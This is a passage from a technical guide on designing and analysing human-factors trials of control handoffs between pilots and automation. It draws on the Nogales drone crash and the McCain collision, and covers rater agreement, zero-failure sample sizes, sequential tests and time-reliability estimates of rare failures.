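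The same findings show a problem with using written procedures to score skipped steps. The procedures on the bridge did not explain how to transfer control between stations, so a tester who took the list of required steps from them would have found that the crew skipped none. The list has to come from an analysis of how the system works.

### Sorting the faults

| Fault | Error type | Measure that would have caught it |
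|---|---|---|
| Nogales: the pilot does not use the checklist | Skipped step | Video scored against a list of steps |
| Nogales: the fuel lever is in the middle | Controls not matched | Automatic comparison of the two consoles before the transfer |
| Nogales: the crew think a working console has frozen | Wrong belief about control | A probe question: "Which console can fly the aircraft now?" |
| Nogales: the crew cut the link to a gliding aircraft | Wrong action | A list of acceptable responses to an engine failure |
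| McCain: the lee helmsman has the steering and does not know it | Wrong belief about control | The control log compared with what each operator says |
| McCain: the lee helmsman moves one throttle as if both were linked | Wrong mode | The throttle mode compared with the commands |
| McCain: aft steering takes over with left rudder ordered | Controls not matched | The rudder order compared with the intended course at the transfer |
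| McCain: aft steering takes over 11 seconds after the helm has regained control | Arguably, taking control when none was needed | A check of whether the previous station was steering normally |

The table does not include "no response", although a log of the lee helm's steering would have appeared to show one for 142 seconds. Testers should therefore use this category only after ruling out the others.

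Each of these faults fits a type in the classification, but the types are so broad that almost any fault would. A harder test is whether two people working separately would sort the faults the same way. The types also describe what operators did without explaining why. The NTSB's summary of *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* gives the probable cause as poor Navy oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. A high error count may likewise be a reason to change the helicopter's controls or the training rather than the pilots.

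### From control stations to automation

Except for the lost-link procedure at Nogales, these transfers were between staffed stations. Some of the faults could happen just as easily between a pilot and an autopilot. The vehicle is already moving when control changes, and the new controls may command something different from the old ones. After a strong correction by the autopilot, a centred stick can be as wrong as the lever was at Nogales. Control can also pass to or from automation without anyone noticing, particularly if a light touch on the stick is enough to disengage it.

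The accidents provide much less evidence about the out-of-the-loop problem, because the helmsman had been steering by hand and the Nogales pilot was already in charge of the aircraft when his console froze. People at two stations can also ask each other who has control, whereas a pilot can learn what the automation is doing only from its displays and behaviour.

Two accidents also cannot show how often such transfers fail. *Human Factors Considerations in Migration of Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Operator Control* (Tvaryanas, 2006), a US Air Force review published two months before the Nogales crash, noted that earlier drone mishaps had occurred when the receiving station was improperly configured. The mismatch at Nogales was therefore a known kind of fault. But calculating a failure rate also requires the number of successful transfers, which the review does not give.

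### Errors per handoff, per opportunity and per hour

The same errors can produce very different rates depending on whether they are divided by opportunities or by hours. Suppose that only two of the six takeover situations in the example trial require the pilot to choose a mode. With 24 pilots, there are 48 opportunities for a wrong-mode error. If each of the 240 automated runs lasts 30 minutes, the trial covers 120 hours. The testers then repeat the trial with a new panel that chooses the mode automatically in one of the two situations, which leaves 24 opportunities.

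| | Old panel | New panel |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-mode errors | 6 | 4 |
| Per handoff | 6/144 = 4.2% | 4/144 = 2.8% |
| Per opportunity | 6/48 = 12.5% | 4/24 = 16.7% |
| Per hour | 6/120 = 0.050 | 4/120 = 0.033 |

The new panel looks better per handoff and worse per opportunity. Both results could be right, because the panel removed half the choices but may have made the remaining ones harder. An army choosing between the panels should care most about errors per handoff, while a designer looking for the next thing to fix needs the rate per opportunity. (With so few errors, either difference could also be chance.)

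The hourly error rate depends mainly on how many takeovers the script includes. The trial has 1.2 scored takeovers an hour. If the real helicopter needed one every 50 hours, and pilots did equally well, the old panel would produce one wrong-mode error every 1,200 hours, compared with one every 20 in the trial. Pilots who take over that rarely might do worse, so even the 1,200-hour figure may be too optimistic. Unneeded takeovers are still best counted per hour, because there are no requests to count them against.

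An hourly accident rate can look low even when each handoff is risky. The airframe in the Nogales accident had flown 1,217 hours, which gives a rate of one accident in 1,217 hours. A log in the ground station listed 16 console freezes since December 2005, but the NTSB does not report how many led to a switch between consoles. If few did, the chance of an accident in each switch may have been high.

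Hourly error rates also may not show when errors happen. Tvaryanas cites a laboratory study by Kidd and Kinkade in which air traffic controllers performed markedly worse in the first five minutes after taking over. Watching and listening to the traffic beforehand, or sharing control for a while, roughly halved this drop in performance. If most errors come just after a changeover, doubling the length of each shift will nearly halve the hourly rate without making any changeover safer.

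Another study in the review found that nearly half of controllers' operational errors came within 30 minutes of starting at a position. This seems to support the same conclusion, but the review does not give the usual length of a session. If controllers worked for an hour at a time, errors spread evenly over the hour would produce about the same result. The finding that errors were most frequent in the first 15 minutes could also arise because fewer controllers were still at work later on, unless the researchers adjusted for this.

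### Writing the failure criterion

A failure criterion turns the logs into a yes or no for each handoff. In the example trial, a takeover fails if it breaks any one of three rules:

- **Time limit:** The pilot must make a purposeful input within 20 seconds of the request reaching the cockpit.
- **Safety margin:** For two minutes after the automation disengages, the helicopter must stay at least 50 feet from the ground, and the pilot must not shut down anything it needs to keep flying.
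- **Authority check:** The pilot must never spend more than one second steering while the automation has control, or with hands off the controls while it does not. The pilot must also say "I have control" on taking over, and the mode log must agree.

Pilot B passes despite taking 9 seconds. Pilot C fails the authority check because the faulty automation had control for two seconds while Pilot C was steering. Pilot A passes but never noticed the ridge, which is one reason to report awareness alongside the failure rate.

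The accidents help show whether the rules are strict enough. On the McCain, a similar authority check would have recorded a failure about a second after the lee helm took the steering, more than three minutes before the collision. At Nogales, the aircraft stayed in the air for about 17 minutes after the transfer. With a safety margin that covered only distance to the ground and no rule about shutting things down, a trial that stopped scoring after two minutes would have counted that transfer as a success.

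The testers should record the reason for each number. The 20 seconds come from the terrain, and the one second allows for the moment of switching. The 50 feet is a judgement about acceptable risk, so the report should also give the failure rate at 40 and 60 feet. If pilots also come closer than 50 feet in, say, 3% of their manual baseline runs, the handoff probably didn't cause every broken margin after a takeover.

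Researchers need to decide in advance how to treat takeovers with a broken recording, as they do for interventions by a safety pilot. The plan might exclude these takeovers, provided the report states how many there were.

### Why a composite score can hide a crash

A weighted composite score adds the measures instead. Suppose speed counts for 60% of the score, and clearance and authority for 20% each. The speed score falls evenly from 100 points for an instant response to zero at 20 seconds. Clearance and authority each earn 100 points if the pilot follows the rule for that measure, and zero otherwise. Pilot D responds in 2 seconds but turns the wrong way and hits the hillside.

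| | Speed | Clearance | Authority | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot B | 55 | 100 | 100 | 73 |
| Pilot D | 90 | 0 | 100 | 74 |

Pilot D, who crashed, gets the higher score. Equal weights would correct the order, giving Pilot B 85 and Pilot D 63. But a pilot who responded in 2 seconds, cleared the hill and broke only the authority rule would also score 63. Different weights would fix that case but could create similar ones, because a weighted sum always lets a high enough score on one quality make up for a low score on another.

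Composite scores could help testers compare two designs because they retain information that a yes-or-no criterion discards, such as the difference between a clearance of 51 feet and one of 150. Testers can apply the failure criterion first, then use a composite score to compare only the takeovers that passed.

### Do two raters see the same failures?

Software can check the time limit and the clearance, but people have to make other judgements, such as whether a muttered remark shows that the pilot thought the automation was still flying. Suppose two raters separately watch all 144 takeovers and mark each as a failure or a success.

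| | Rater 2: failure | Rater 2: success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: failure | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Rater 1: success | 4 | 130 | 134 |
| Total | 10 | 134 | 144 |

The two raters agree on 136 of the 144 takeovers, or 94%. Most of that agreement comes from the many takeovers in which nothing went wrong. If Rater 2 had marked every takeover a success, the two would still have agreed on 134, or 93%.

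Naujoks and colleagues allowed for chance agreement with weighted kappa. Yes-or-no ratings need only the simpler Cohen's kappa. Each rater marks 10/144 of the takeovers as failures and 134/144 as successes. If they did so at random, the expected agreement would be:

(10/144)² + (134/144)² = 0.871

Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (0.944 − 0.871) / (1 − 0.871) ≈ 0.57

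The sleeping rater would get a kappa of zero. A value of 0.57 is just below the minimum of 0.6 that Naujoks and colleagues recommend for their driving ratings. It is also imprecise, because it depends on only 14 takeovers that at least one rater called a failure. If we treat the takeovers as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.3 to 0.8.

Kappa depends on how common failures are. If the raters had agreed on 68 failures and 68 successes and split the same eight disputes evenly, raw agreement would still be 94%, but kappa would be 0.89. Testers should therefore avoid comparing kappas from trials with very different failure rates.

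A more direct check is to measure agreement on failures alone. Each rater marked 10 takeovers as failures, but only 6 were the same, so when one rater marked a failure, the other agreed 60% of the time. For successes, the figure is 97%. Comparing only the totals would have hidden this disagreement, because both raters report a failure rate of 6.9%. The rate would be 4.2% if every disputed takeover were a success and 9.7% if every one were a failure. That range reflects only the raters' disagreement, not the added uncertainty from the limited number of takeovers.

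The raters can practise on clips from pilot runs, about half of them failures, so that they see enough difficult cases to find out where they disagree. In the trial, a third rater can settle disputes without knowing how the others voted. Clips used to judge authority or skipped steps should stop before the outcome, since a rater who has just watched a helicopter hit a hillside will probably find more errors in the seconds before impact.

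## How many handoffs a trial needs when failures are rare

Even if the raters agree about every takeover, a trial with no failures may just have been too short for one to occur. The number of handoffs needed depends on what the testers want to learn. A commander deciding whether to field the helicopter wants evidence that failures are rarer than some limit. An engineer choosing between two alarms wants to know which leads to fewer failures, and a safety team wants to find kinds of failure that nobody has thought of. A trial that suits one of them may be far too small for another. *Best Practices and Statistical Measures of Merit for Assessing Test Designs* (2013), by the director of the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), likewise states that no single method of judging a test design fits every goal.

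### Counting clean takeovers

If every takeover has the same chance p of failing, and no result affects the next, the chance that n takeovers all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want a bad system to have little chance of passing, and the usual choice is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For a limit of 1%, this gives 298.1, which rounds up to 299. The simulator hours below are based on 50 minutes per scored takeover, as in the example trial, including time spent on uneventful runs and false alarms.

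| Limit on the failure rate | Takeovers needed, all clean | Simulator time |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 49 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 249 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,496 hours |

A run of 299 takeovers without a failure supports a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, meaning that a helicopter with a rate of 1% or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. The probability that this helicopter's rate is below 1% also depends on how plausible such a low rate was before the trial, so it need not be 95%.

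The upper limit after n clean takeovers is about 3/n, which can be calculated without logarithms. This approximation works because ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided they have more than 30 patients. If all 144 takeovers in the example trial were clean, the limit would be 3/144, or 2.1%.

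That figure is the highest failure rate reasonably consistent with the data, and it is easy to misuse as an estimate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining several such limits makes the result more pessimistic than intended. The example trial has six takeover situations, each flown 24 times. With no failures, the exact limit for each situation is 11.7%, so the average of the six limits is also 11.7%, but the limit from the pooled data is 2.1%. The helicopter therefore has a fairly low failure rate across this mix of situations, though any one situation could still be quite dangerous, with a failure rate as high as 11.7%.

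The same 11.7% applies to the 24 first takeovers. Supporting a first-exposure failure rate below 1% would take 299 pilots.

### The car industry's 20 drivers

Car makers use a much smaller zero-failure test. A European code of practice for driver-assistance systems, from the RESPONSE 3 research project, lets them put 20 ordinary drivers through a hazardous situation, such as a takeover. If all 20 keep control, the car maker may conclude that at least 85% of drivers would.

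*How Many Participants Are Required for Validation of Automated Vehicle Interfaces* (2021), by researchers at BMW, explains where the 85% comes from. If only 85% of drivers could control the situation, all 20 drivers in a test would succeed about 3.9% of the time (0.85²⁰), which is below the usual 5% significance level. The highest success rate the test can support at that level is 86% (0.05^(1/20)), so even if all 20 drivers succeed, the true failure rate could still be about one in seven.

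Nineteen drivers would also have been enough for 85%. The BMW researchers suggest that the extra driver comes from a two-sided test, which guards against errors in both directions, but a standard two-sided calculation requires 23. The rule may use 20 just because it is a round number.

When some participants fail, a trial supports a much lower success rate than the one observed. Under the US road safety regulator's guidelines on driver distraction, a display passes if 21 of 24 people meet the criteria for where they look. That is 87.5% of the sample, but it supports a rate of only about 71% among drivers in general. The BMW researchers calculate that showing a success rate of at least 85% takes 20 drivers if none fail, 30 if one fails and 40 if two fail. They recommend 59 drivers, which leaves room for four failures, because some participants will fail for reasons unrelated to the car, such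 as misunderstanding a question.

The BMW researchers also apply the test to takeover times from an earlier experiment by Naujoks and colleagues, with 21 or 22 drivers in each condition. Every driver who heard a warning sound put their hands on the wheel within a 7-second limit, which supports a success rate of at least 85%. With only a visual warning, some drivers took more than 20 seconds, so that version fails the test. The researchers chose the 7-second limit as an illustration after the data were in, so the example shows how the test works but does not validate the warning sound.

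Their suggestion to judge each criterion separately would be risky in a handoff trial. In a test with five criteria and 45 participants, two people could fail each criterion and the system would still pass. If those were different people each time, 10 of the 45 would have failed at least one. The example trial avoids this by counting a takeover as a failure if it breaks any of the trial's three rules.

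The car industry does not use the 86% limit alone. Weitzel (2013) explains in *Objective Controllability Assessment for Unintended ADAS Reactions* that the safety standard ISO 26262 combines controllability with how often the situation arises and how badly people could be hurt. A helicopter programme that borrowed the 20-person test without the rest of that analysis would have very weak evidence of safety. According to the code of practice, a statistical proof with test drivers is too much work for the most controllable class of situations, and Weitzel notes that car makers commonly rely on expert judgement to separate that class from the next.

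### Good systems that fail the test

A zero-failure test protects the army from accepting a bad helicopter, but it can also reject a good one. Statisticians call the chance of accepting a bad system the consumer's risk, and the chance of rejecting a good one the producer's risk.

A helicopter with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the permitted 1%, has only a 22% chance of completing all 299 takeovers without a failure (0.995²⁹⁹), which it must do to pass the test. The producer's risk is therefore 78%. To have an 80% chance of passing, the helicopter would need a failure rate of about 0.075%.

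Allowing a few failures helps only if the trial gets longer. In each row of this table, the consumer's risk is 5% for a limit of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Takeovers needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.5% | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% | 92% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% | 97% |

A helicopter that fails in one takeover in 1,000 has a good chance of passing a trial of 473 takeovers. One that fails in one in 200 (0.5%) would need a trial of about 1,940 takeovers, with up to 12 failures allowed, to have an 80% chance of passing. The army should therefore ask the manufacturer what failure rate it expects before choosing a test. If the expected rate is 0.5%, a 299-takeover test will probably end in a rejection that is little evidence of whether the helicopter meets the limit.

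Car tests have the same problem. According to Weitzel, a situation that 99% of drivers can control has only a 75% chance of passing. That figure fits the 29-driver test, which supports the claim that 90% of drivers can control the situation. With 20 drivers, the chance of passing is 82%.

A single failure decides the outcome of a zero-failure test, so the manufacturer has a strong incentive to dispute it by arguing, for example, that the pilot was ill or the recording was faulty. This is another reason to fix the scoring rules in advance.

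### Six takeovers by one pilot

So far, the calculations have treated takeovers as independent, but a pilot who misreads the display once is more likely than others to misread it again. The design effect is the factor by which this reduces the information in a sample:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of takeovers per pilot, and ρ is the within-person correlation. ρ is 0 if two takeovers by one pilot are no more alike than two by different pilots, and 1 if each pilot gets the same result every time. With six takeovers per pilot and ρ = 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2, so 144 takeovers give about as much information as 72 independent ones.

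| Trial with 144 clean takeovers | Design effect | Counts as | Approximate upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 pilots, 1 takeover each | 1 | 144 | 2.1% |
| 24 pilots, 6 each | 2 | 72 | 4.1% |
| 12 pilots, 12 each | 3.2 | 45 | 6.4% |

Adding takeovers per pilot has rapidly diminishing returns. With 24 pilots, going from six takeovers each to 12 doubles the simulator time but lowers the limit only from 4.1% to 3.3%. Having 48 pilots fly six each would lower it to 2.1% with the same total number of takeovers. The smaller group saves recruitment and training, but its limit is more than 50% higher. By the same approximation, a 1% limit with six takeovers per pilot requires about 100 pilots.

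These limits are approximate because the formula describes how much an average varies, and a trial with no failures shows no variation. A fuller model, in which the pilots' failure rates follow a beta distribution with the same correlation, gives limits of about 3.1% for 24 pilots and 4.2% for 12. The simpler formula is too cautious here, but both calculations give smaller limits with more pilots.

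The correlation is harder to choose because testers cannot estimate it from a trial without failures, where every pilot has the same record. They have to take it from an earlier trial or try several values. Under the simple formula, the limit for 24 pilots is about 3% with a correlation of 0.1 and about 6% with a correlation of 0.4. The latency data are only a rough guide. In the latency model for the example trial, differences between pilots account for 36% of the variation (0.3² out of 0.3² + 0.4²), but rare failures usually correlate less strongly than the underlying latencies.

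### Using earlier evidence

Testers usually have some evidence before a trial begins, perhaps from a previous version of the helicopter or a cheaper simulator. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence, called the prior, with the new data. The Department of Defense guidebook on autonomous systems recommends this method for updating beliefs about performance as results come in.

Analysts who want a prior that assumes no knowledge of the failure rate must still choose among several, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* points out that these can lead to conflicting conclusions when nothing has failed. If we treat the 144 clean takeovers as independent, a uniform prior, which makes every failure rate equally likely beforehand, gives an upper limit of 2.0%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives 1.3%. The paper recommends using all the available information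 openly instead of trying to be conservative, because a cautious limit can lead to poor decisions when someone uses it in a later calculation.

In a handoff trial, that could mean adding 200 clean takeovers from a desktop simulator at half weight, because the simulator lacks the feel of the real stick. They would count as 100 extra clean takeovers, and the limit with a uniform prior would fall from 2.0% to 1.2%. Much of that improvement depends on a judgement about how much weight a desktop takeover should get. The testers should write down the weight and their reasons before the trial, and report the limit with and without the earlier data.

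### Comparing two designs

A trial needs far more takeovers to tell two low failure rates apart than to show that one rate is low. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Under DOT&E's *Scientific Test and Analysis Techniques* guidance, test plans should state the power, the confidence and the size of the effect the test is meant to detect.

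For two designs with failure rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of independent takeovers per design is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. With failure rates of 2% and 1%, the trial needs about 2,300 takeovers per design. With 10% and 5% it needs about 430, and with 20% and 10% about 200. One rate is double the other in each case, but the trial needs more takeovers when failures are rarer.

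If testers split the 144 takeovers of the example trial equally between two such designs, they would expect 1.4 failures with the worse one and 0.7 with the better one. The better design could easily have more failures by chance.

The number of takeovers needed to compare two designs depends heavily on how testers assign pilots. If each pilot flies six takeovers with only one design, the design effect of 2 doubles the requirement to about 4,600 takeovers per design, or some 770 pilots for each. If every pilot instead flies six takeovers with each design, differences in pilot skill largely cancel out. In the simplest case, the design effect becomes 1 − ρ, or 0.8, and the requirement falls to about 1,850 takeovers per design, which about 310 pilots could fly in total. Repeated takeovers by the same pilots can therefore make a comparison more precise, even though they loosen a limit on the failure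 rate.

Flying both designs has drawbacks, however. Half the pilots will have their first surprise with one design and half with the other, and practice with the first alarm may affect how pilots respond to the second.

Few programmes can recruit even 310 pilots, so testers often compare designs on latency or another continuous measure, which requires far fewer takeovers. Suppose, using the latency model from the example trial, one interface makes every pilot's responses 22% slower. If 12 pilots each fly six takeovers with one interface and 12 others each fly six with the other, the power is about 28%. If all 24 pilots each fly three takeovers with each interface, the power is about 85% from the same total of 144 takeovers. But quicker responses may not mean fewer failures, as Pilot A showed.

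### Simulating the trial before running it

These formulas leave out much of what happens in a real trial. Pilots improve with practice, some recordings fail, and the new interface may slow some pilots more than others. Testers can include all of this by simulating the trial on a computer, with invented pilots instead of real ones:

1. Write down the model that the trial will use, such as the mixed-effects model for latency, and choose plausible values for every quantity in it.
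2. Draw 24 imaginary pilots from the model, generate their takeovers in the planned order, and delete as many results as the testers expect to lose.
3. Analyse the imaginary data exactly as the plan says, and note whether the analysis detects the difference between designs.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times. The share of runs that detect the difference is the power.
5. Set the difference to zero and repeat. About 5% of runs should now find a difference, and if many more do, the analysis is faulty.

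With 2,000 runs, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to within about two percentage points. The assumptions are a bigger source of error, so testers should try several values for how much pilots differ, especially if their estimate of that variation comes from a small earlier study.

Simulating the trial before it takes up 24 pilots' time can also show when a planned analysis won't work. If the true failure rate is 1%, 144 independent takeovers will contain no failures about 24% of the time, and a mixed model of failures then cannot produce useful estimates.

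### Stopping early

If the first 20 takeovers include five failures, flying another 279 seems wasteful. In a sequential test, testers check the results as they come in and stop once they have enough evidence to reach a conclusion. The mathematician Abraham Wald developed the best-known version for the US military during the Second World War, after a naval officer asked for a rule that would end anti-aircraft gunnery tests early. *A Review of Sequential Analysis* (Wojton, Medlin and colleagues, 2020) concludes that American defence testers use such methods too little and that autonomous systems are a promising application.

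The plan has to include stopping rules, because extending a test after a failure gives an unreliable system a second chance to pass. A test of 299 takeovers with no failures and a test of 473 with one failure both support a 1% limit, and each has a 5% consumer's risk when used alone. But if the army runs the first test, sees one failure, and flies another 174 takeovers to complete the second, a helicopter with a 1% failure rate has a 7.6% chance of passing overall. The BMW researchers warn against the same practice with drivers. If a car maker tests 20 drivers and adds 10 more whenever exactly one fails, a car that only 85% of drivers can control passes 6.6% of the time instead of 3.9%.

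A two-stage test can allow a second chance without raising the consumer's risk if the first stage is made slightly harder to pass. The helicopter flies 311 takeovers. It passes if all are clean and is rejected if two or more fail. If exactly one fails, it flies another 311, which must all be clean. A helicopter with a failure rate of 1% passes 5.0% of the time, which is the consumer's risk. One with a rate of 0.1% needs 382 takeovers on average and passes 90% of the time, almost as often as with the fixed test of 473 takeovers.

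Testers should check both risks of any such plan, failing a good batch and passing a bad one. *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005), from the Department of Defense's Reliability Analysis Center (RAC), gives an example for devices that should survive a mission 90% of the time. A batch passes if at least 16 of 20 devices survive. If 14 or 15 survive, the testers try another 20, and the batch passes if at least 33 of the 40 survive. The second round raises a good batch's chance of passing from 95.7% to 98.2%, while the average number of devices tested rises only from 20 to 20.8. RAC presents this as lowering the risk of a wrong decision, but a batch with an unacceptable survival rate of 80% also passes more often, 67% of the time instead of 63%. An army that copied the plan would accept most such batches, though RAC offers it as an illustration and does not claim it is the best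 plan.

Wald's sequential probability ratio test checks the evidence after every takeover. The testers choose a bad failure rate, such as 1%, and a good one, such as 0.1%, and calculate how much more likely the results so far are under the bad rate. Each failure multiplies this ratio by 0.01/0.001 = 10, and each clean takeover multiplies it by 0.99/0.999, or about 0.991. RAC gives approximate stopping points:

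- reject when the ratio rises above (1 − β)/α
- accept when it falls below β/(1 − α)

Here α is the producer's risk and β the consumer's risk. If testers set α at 20% and β at 5%, they reject above 4.75 and accept below 0.0625. A helicopter with no failures passes after 307 takeovers. A failure in any of the first 83 takeovers ends the test with a rejection, and a single later failure delays acceptance until takeover 562. Because the stopping points are approximate, a helicopter with a 1% failure rate passes 5.5% of the time, slightly more than the planned 5%. Testers can correct this by lowering the acceptance point a little.

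The ratio assumes that takeovers are independent, so six takeovers by one careless pilot could stop the test even if they reflect the pilot more than the helicopter. It is safer to check the results only after each group of, say, 12 pilots, and to set the stopping points by simulating the test with the expected correlation between takeovers.

Sequential tests also create practical problems. Wojton and colleagues note that defence programmes often fix the number and conditions of test runs early in formal plans. Scoring may take longer than the gap between runs, and the parties may disagree about what happened. Handoff trials are likely to have all three problems, since two raters have to watch the videos before anyone knows whether a takeover failed. The savings are also hard to predict. MIL-HDBK-781A, a military handbook quoted in the review, advises planning for the longest test the rules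 allow instead of the expected stopping point, so that a close result does not exhaust the budget.

### Finding failures nobody expected

A trial can meet its limit on the failure rate and still miss most of the ways a handoff can go wrong. If a helicopter has ten unknown kinds of failure, each occurring in one takeover in a thousand, its overall failure rate is about 1%. In 299 takeovers, each kind has a 26% chance of appearing at least once, so the testers would see two or three of the ten on average. They would need 2,995 takeovers to have a 95% chance of seeing any particular kind, by the same formula as for a clean test.

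Even those numbers hold only if the trial includes the conditions that cause the failures. The levers on the consoles at Nogales were in different positions, and no number of takeovers with matching levers would have revealed the danger. The Department of Defense guidebook says that repeating identical conditions shows how variable a system is, but not how it performs in other conditions. It puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, threats and teammates in the billions or trillions.

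Testers looking for unknown failures should therefore vary the conditions as much as they can, including combinations that seem unlikely. That conflicts with the other two aims. A failure rate is meaningful only for a stated mix of conditions, ideally the mix that crews will meet in service, and a fair comparison needs both designs to face the same situations. If the script is full of odd cases, the overall failure rate will depend more on the choice of cases than on how the helicopter performs. Testers should run exploratory takeovers separately and leave them out of the failure rate.

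Testers can use the failures they see to roughly estimate how often new kinds will occur. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once, divided by the number of takeovers. If testers see five kinds of failure in 144 takeovers, three of them only once, about 3/144, or 2.1%, of future takeovers under the same conditions should fail in a way the trial has not yet shown. With only three such events the estimate is very rough, but it gives the safety team a reason to keep looking.

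## Estimating rare failures from near misses, harder scenarios and simulation

A trial of 144 takeovers may contain no failures, but some takeovers will have come closer to failing than others. Testers can use how close each one came, or results from harder scenarios, other studies and computer models, to estimate a failure rate too low to measure directly. Each method relies on an assumption in place of the missing data, so testers also need a way to detect when that assumption is wrong.

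### Measuring how close each takeover came

Recording clearance in feet keeps information that a pass-or-fail result discards. If clearances in the example trial follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 feet, a design averaging 101 feet breaks the 50-foot margin in about 2% of takeovers, and one averaging 108 feet breaks it in about 1%. Testers need far fewer takeovers to detect that 7-foot difference in averages than to detect the corresponding difference in failure rates by counting failures.

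| What the testers want | Takeovers needed, pass or fail | Takeovers needed, clearance in feet |
|---|---|---|
| To show a rate below 1% when the true rate is 0.1% (92% chance of passing) | 473 | about 75 |
| To show a rate below 1% when the true rate is 0.5% (80% chance of passing) | about 1,940 | about 410 |
| To tell a rate of 2% from a rate of 1% (80% power) | about 2,300 per design | about 210 per design |

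These figures treat takeovers as independent, so repeated takeovers by the same pilots change them. In the first row, the helicopter passes if its average clearance is at least 2.74 standard deviations above the 50-foot limit, or about 118 feet. A failure rate of exactly 1% would put the average 2.33 standard deviations above the limit, and the extra 0.41 allows for chance.

The saving depends on the bell curve holding at clearances far below those the testers see. Suppose it holds for pilots who turn the right way and predicts a failure rate of 0.1%, but in one takeover in 100 the pilot turns the wrong way and hits the hillside. The true failure rate is then 1.1%, yet 47% of trials with 75 takeovers would contain no wrong turn (0.99^75), and the helicopter would pass most of those.

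Testers can plot the clearances and look for a cluster of low values or a tail longer than the curve predicts. A plot that shows neither is weak evidence about events rarer than any in the data. Clearance doesn't measure other failures, such as confusion over who has control, so testers still have to count those.

### Comparing the time needed with the time available

A second method uses response times. The failure rate is the chance that the time an operator needs is longer than the time available. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, uses this idea in IDHEAS-ECA, its method for estimating how often people fail at tasks in nuclear power plants. The 2022 manual splits the probability of failure into two parts:

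probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t)

P_t is the chance of running out of time. P_c is the chance of failing for another reason, such as misunderstanding the situation, when there is enough time.

Suppose latencies in a handoff trial are lognormal with a median of 6 seconds, and the limit is always 20 seconds. P_t then depends only on the log standard deviation, which is the standard deviation of the latencies' natural logarithms. If the log standard deviation is 0.45, the limit lies (ln 20 − ln 6)/0.45 = 2.68 standard deviations above the median, and 0.4% of latencies exceed it.

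| Log standard deviation | Share of responses over 20 s | Expected in 144 takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.001% | 0.001 |
| 0.45 | 0.4% | 0.5 |
| 0.48 | 0.6% | 0.9 |
| 0.55 | 1.4% | 2.1 |

The manual suggests 0.28 when analysts have only one estimate of the time needed. That value comes from control-room tasks, and the NRC warns that it may be too optimistic elsewhere. The 0.48 comes from driving. In 14 studies that reported both the mean and median takeover times, Zhang and colleagues found that the mean was 1.123 times the median, which implies a log standard deviation of about 0.48 if the times were lognormal. An analyst who used the control-room figure for helicopter pilots could therefore be wrong by a factor of several hundred.

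A small trial cannot measure the spread precisely enough to give a reliable failure rate. Suppose the example trial finds a median of 6 seconds and a log standard deviation of 0.50, which gives a failure rate of 0.8%. If differences between pilots account for 36% of the variation, as in the earlier latency model, the 95% interval for the log standard deviation runs from about 0.43 to 0.58, which includes both 0.45 and 0.55. With uncertainty in the median included, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.5%. That upper limit is only a little better than the upper limit of 3% or 4% that testers would get by counting 144 clean takeovers. With only the 24 first takeovers, the range runs from under 0.1% to about 5%.

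Testers can check the curve's shape where they have data. With these values, about 22 of the 144 latencies should exceed 10 seconds, and about 5 of them 15 seconds. If 12 exceed 15 seconds, the curve is too thin in the tail and the estimate of 0.8% is too low. The evidence for the lognormal shape comes mostly from nuclear plants. According to the manual, the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory fitted four kinds of curve to recorded times for operator actions, and the lognormal fitted best.

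The time available may also vary, because terrain, wind and speed differ between flights. In the manual's example, a crew needs a median of 20 minutes, with a 95th percentile of 24. The time available has a median of 30 minutes and a 95th percentile of 35. The NRC then tries several curves that all match those two figures.

| Time available | Chance of running out of time |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.013% |
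| Lognormal or gamma curve | 0.29% |
| Normal curve | 0.59% |
| Weibull curve | 2.5% |

The highest result is nearly 200 times the lowest. The curves agree on the median and the 95th percentile but differ when the time available is unusually short, which is when a crew runs out of time. One crew in 20 would have less than 25.7 minutes under the lognormal curve and less than 22.8 under the Weibull. An analyst should therefore estimate the shortest available times directly, for example by asking how little time a pilot would have in the worst 5% of valleys.

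Analysts do not always allow for this variation. Another NRC report applies the method to a confined-space scenario with a 60-second limit, which is closer to a helicopter takeover than most control-room tasks are. The report treats the time available as fixed, which makes the estimate too low, according to the manual. Using a single figure for the time needed can also hide the risk from differences between crews, according to *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024).

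For handoffs, the time available and the time needed must also end at the same event. The NRC counts the time needed until the plant reaches a safe state, not just until somebody opens a valve. In the example trial, the 20 seconds end at the last useful input, so testers should compare them with the time of the first purposeful input. Comparing that input with the time of impact would make the estimated chance of failure too low.

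The formula also assumes that the time needed does not depend on the time available, but drivers respond faster in urgent situations. Latencies measured with 20 seconds available would predict that 15% of pilots miss a 10-second limit. If pilots hurry when the ridge is closer, fewer than 15% will miss the limit. The testers can check this by flying some takeovers with 10 seconds available.

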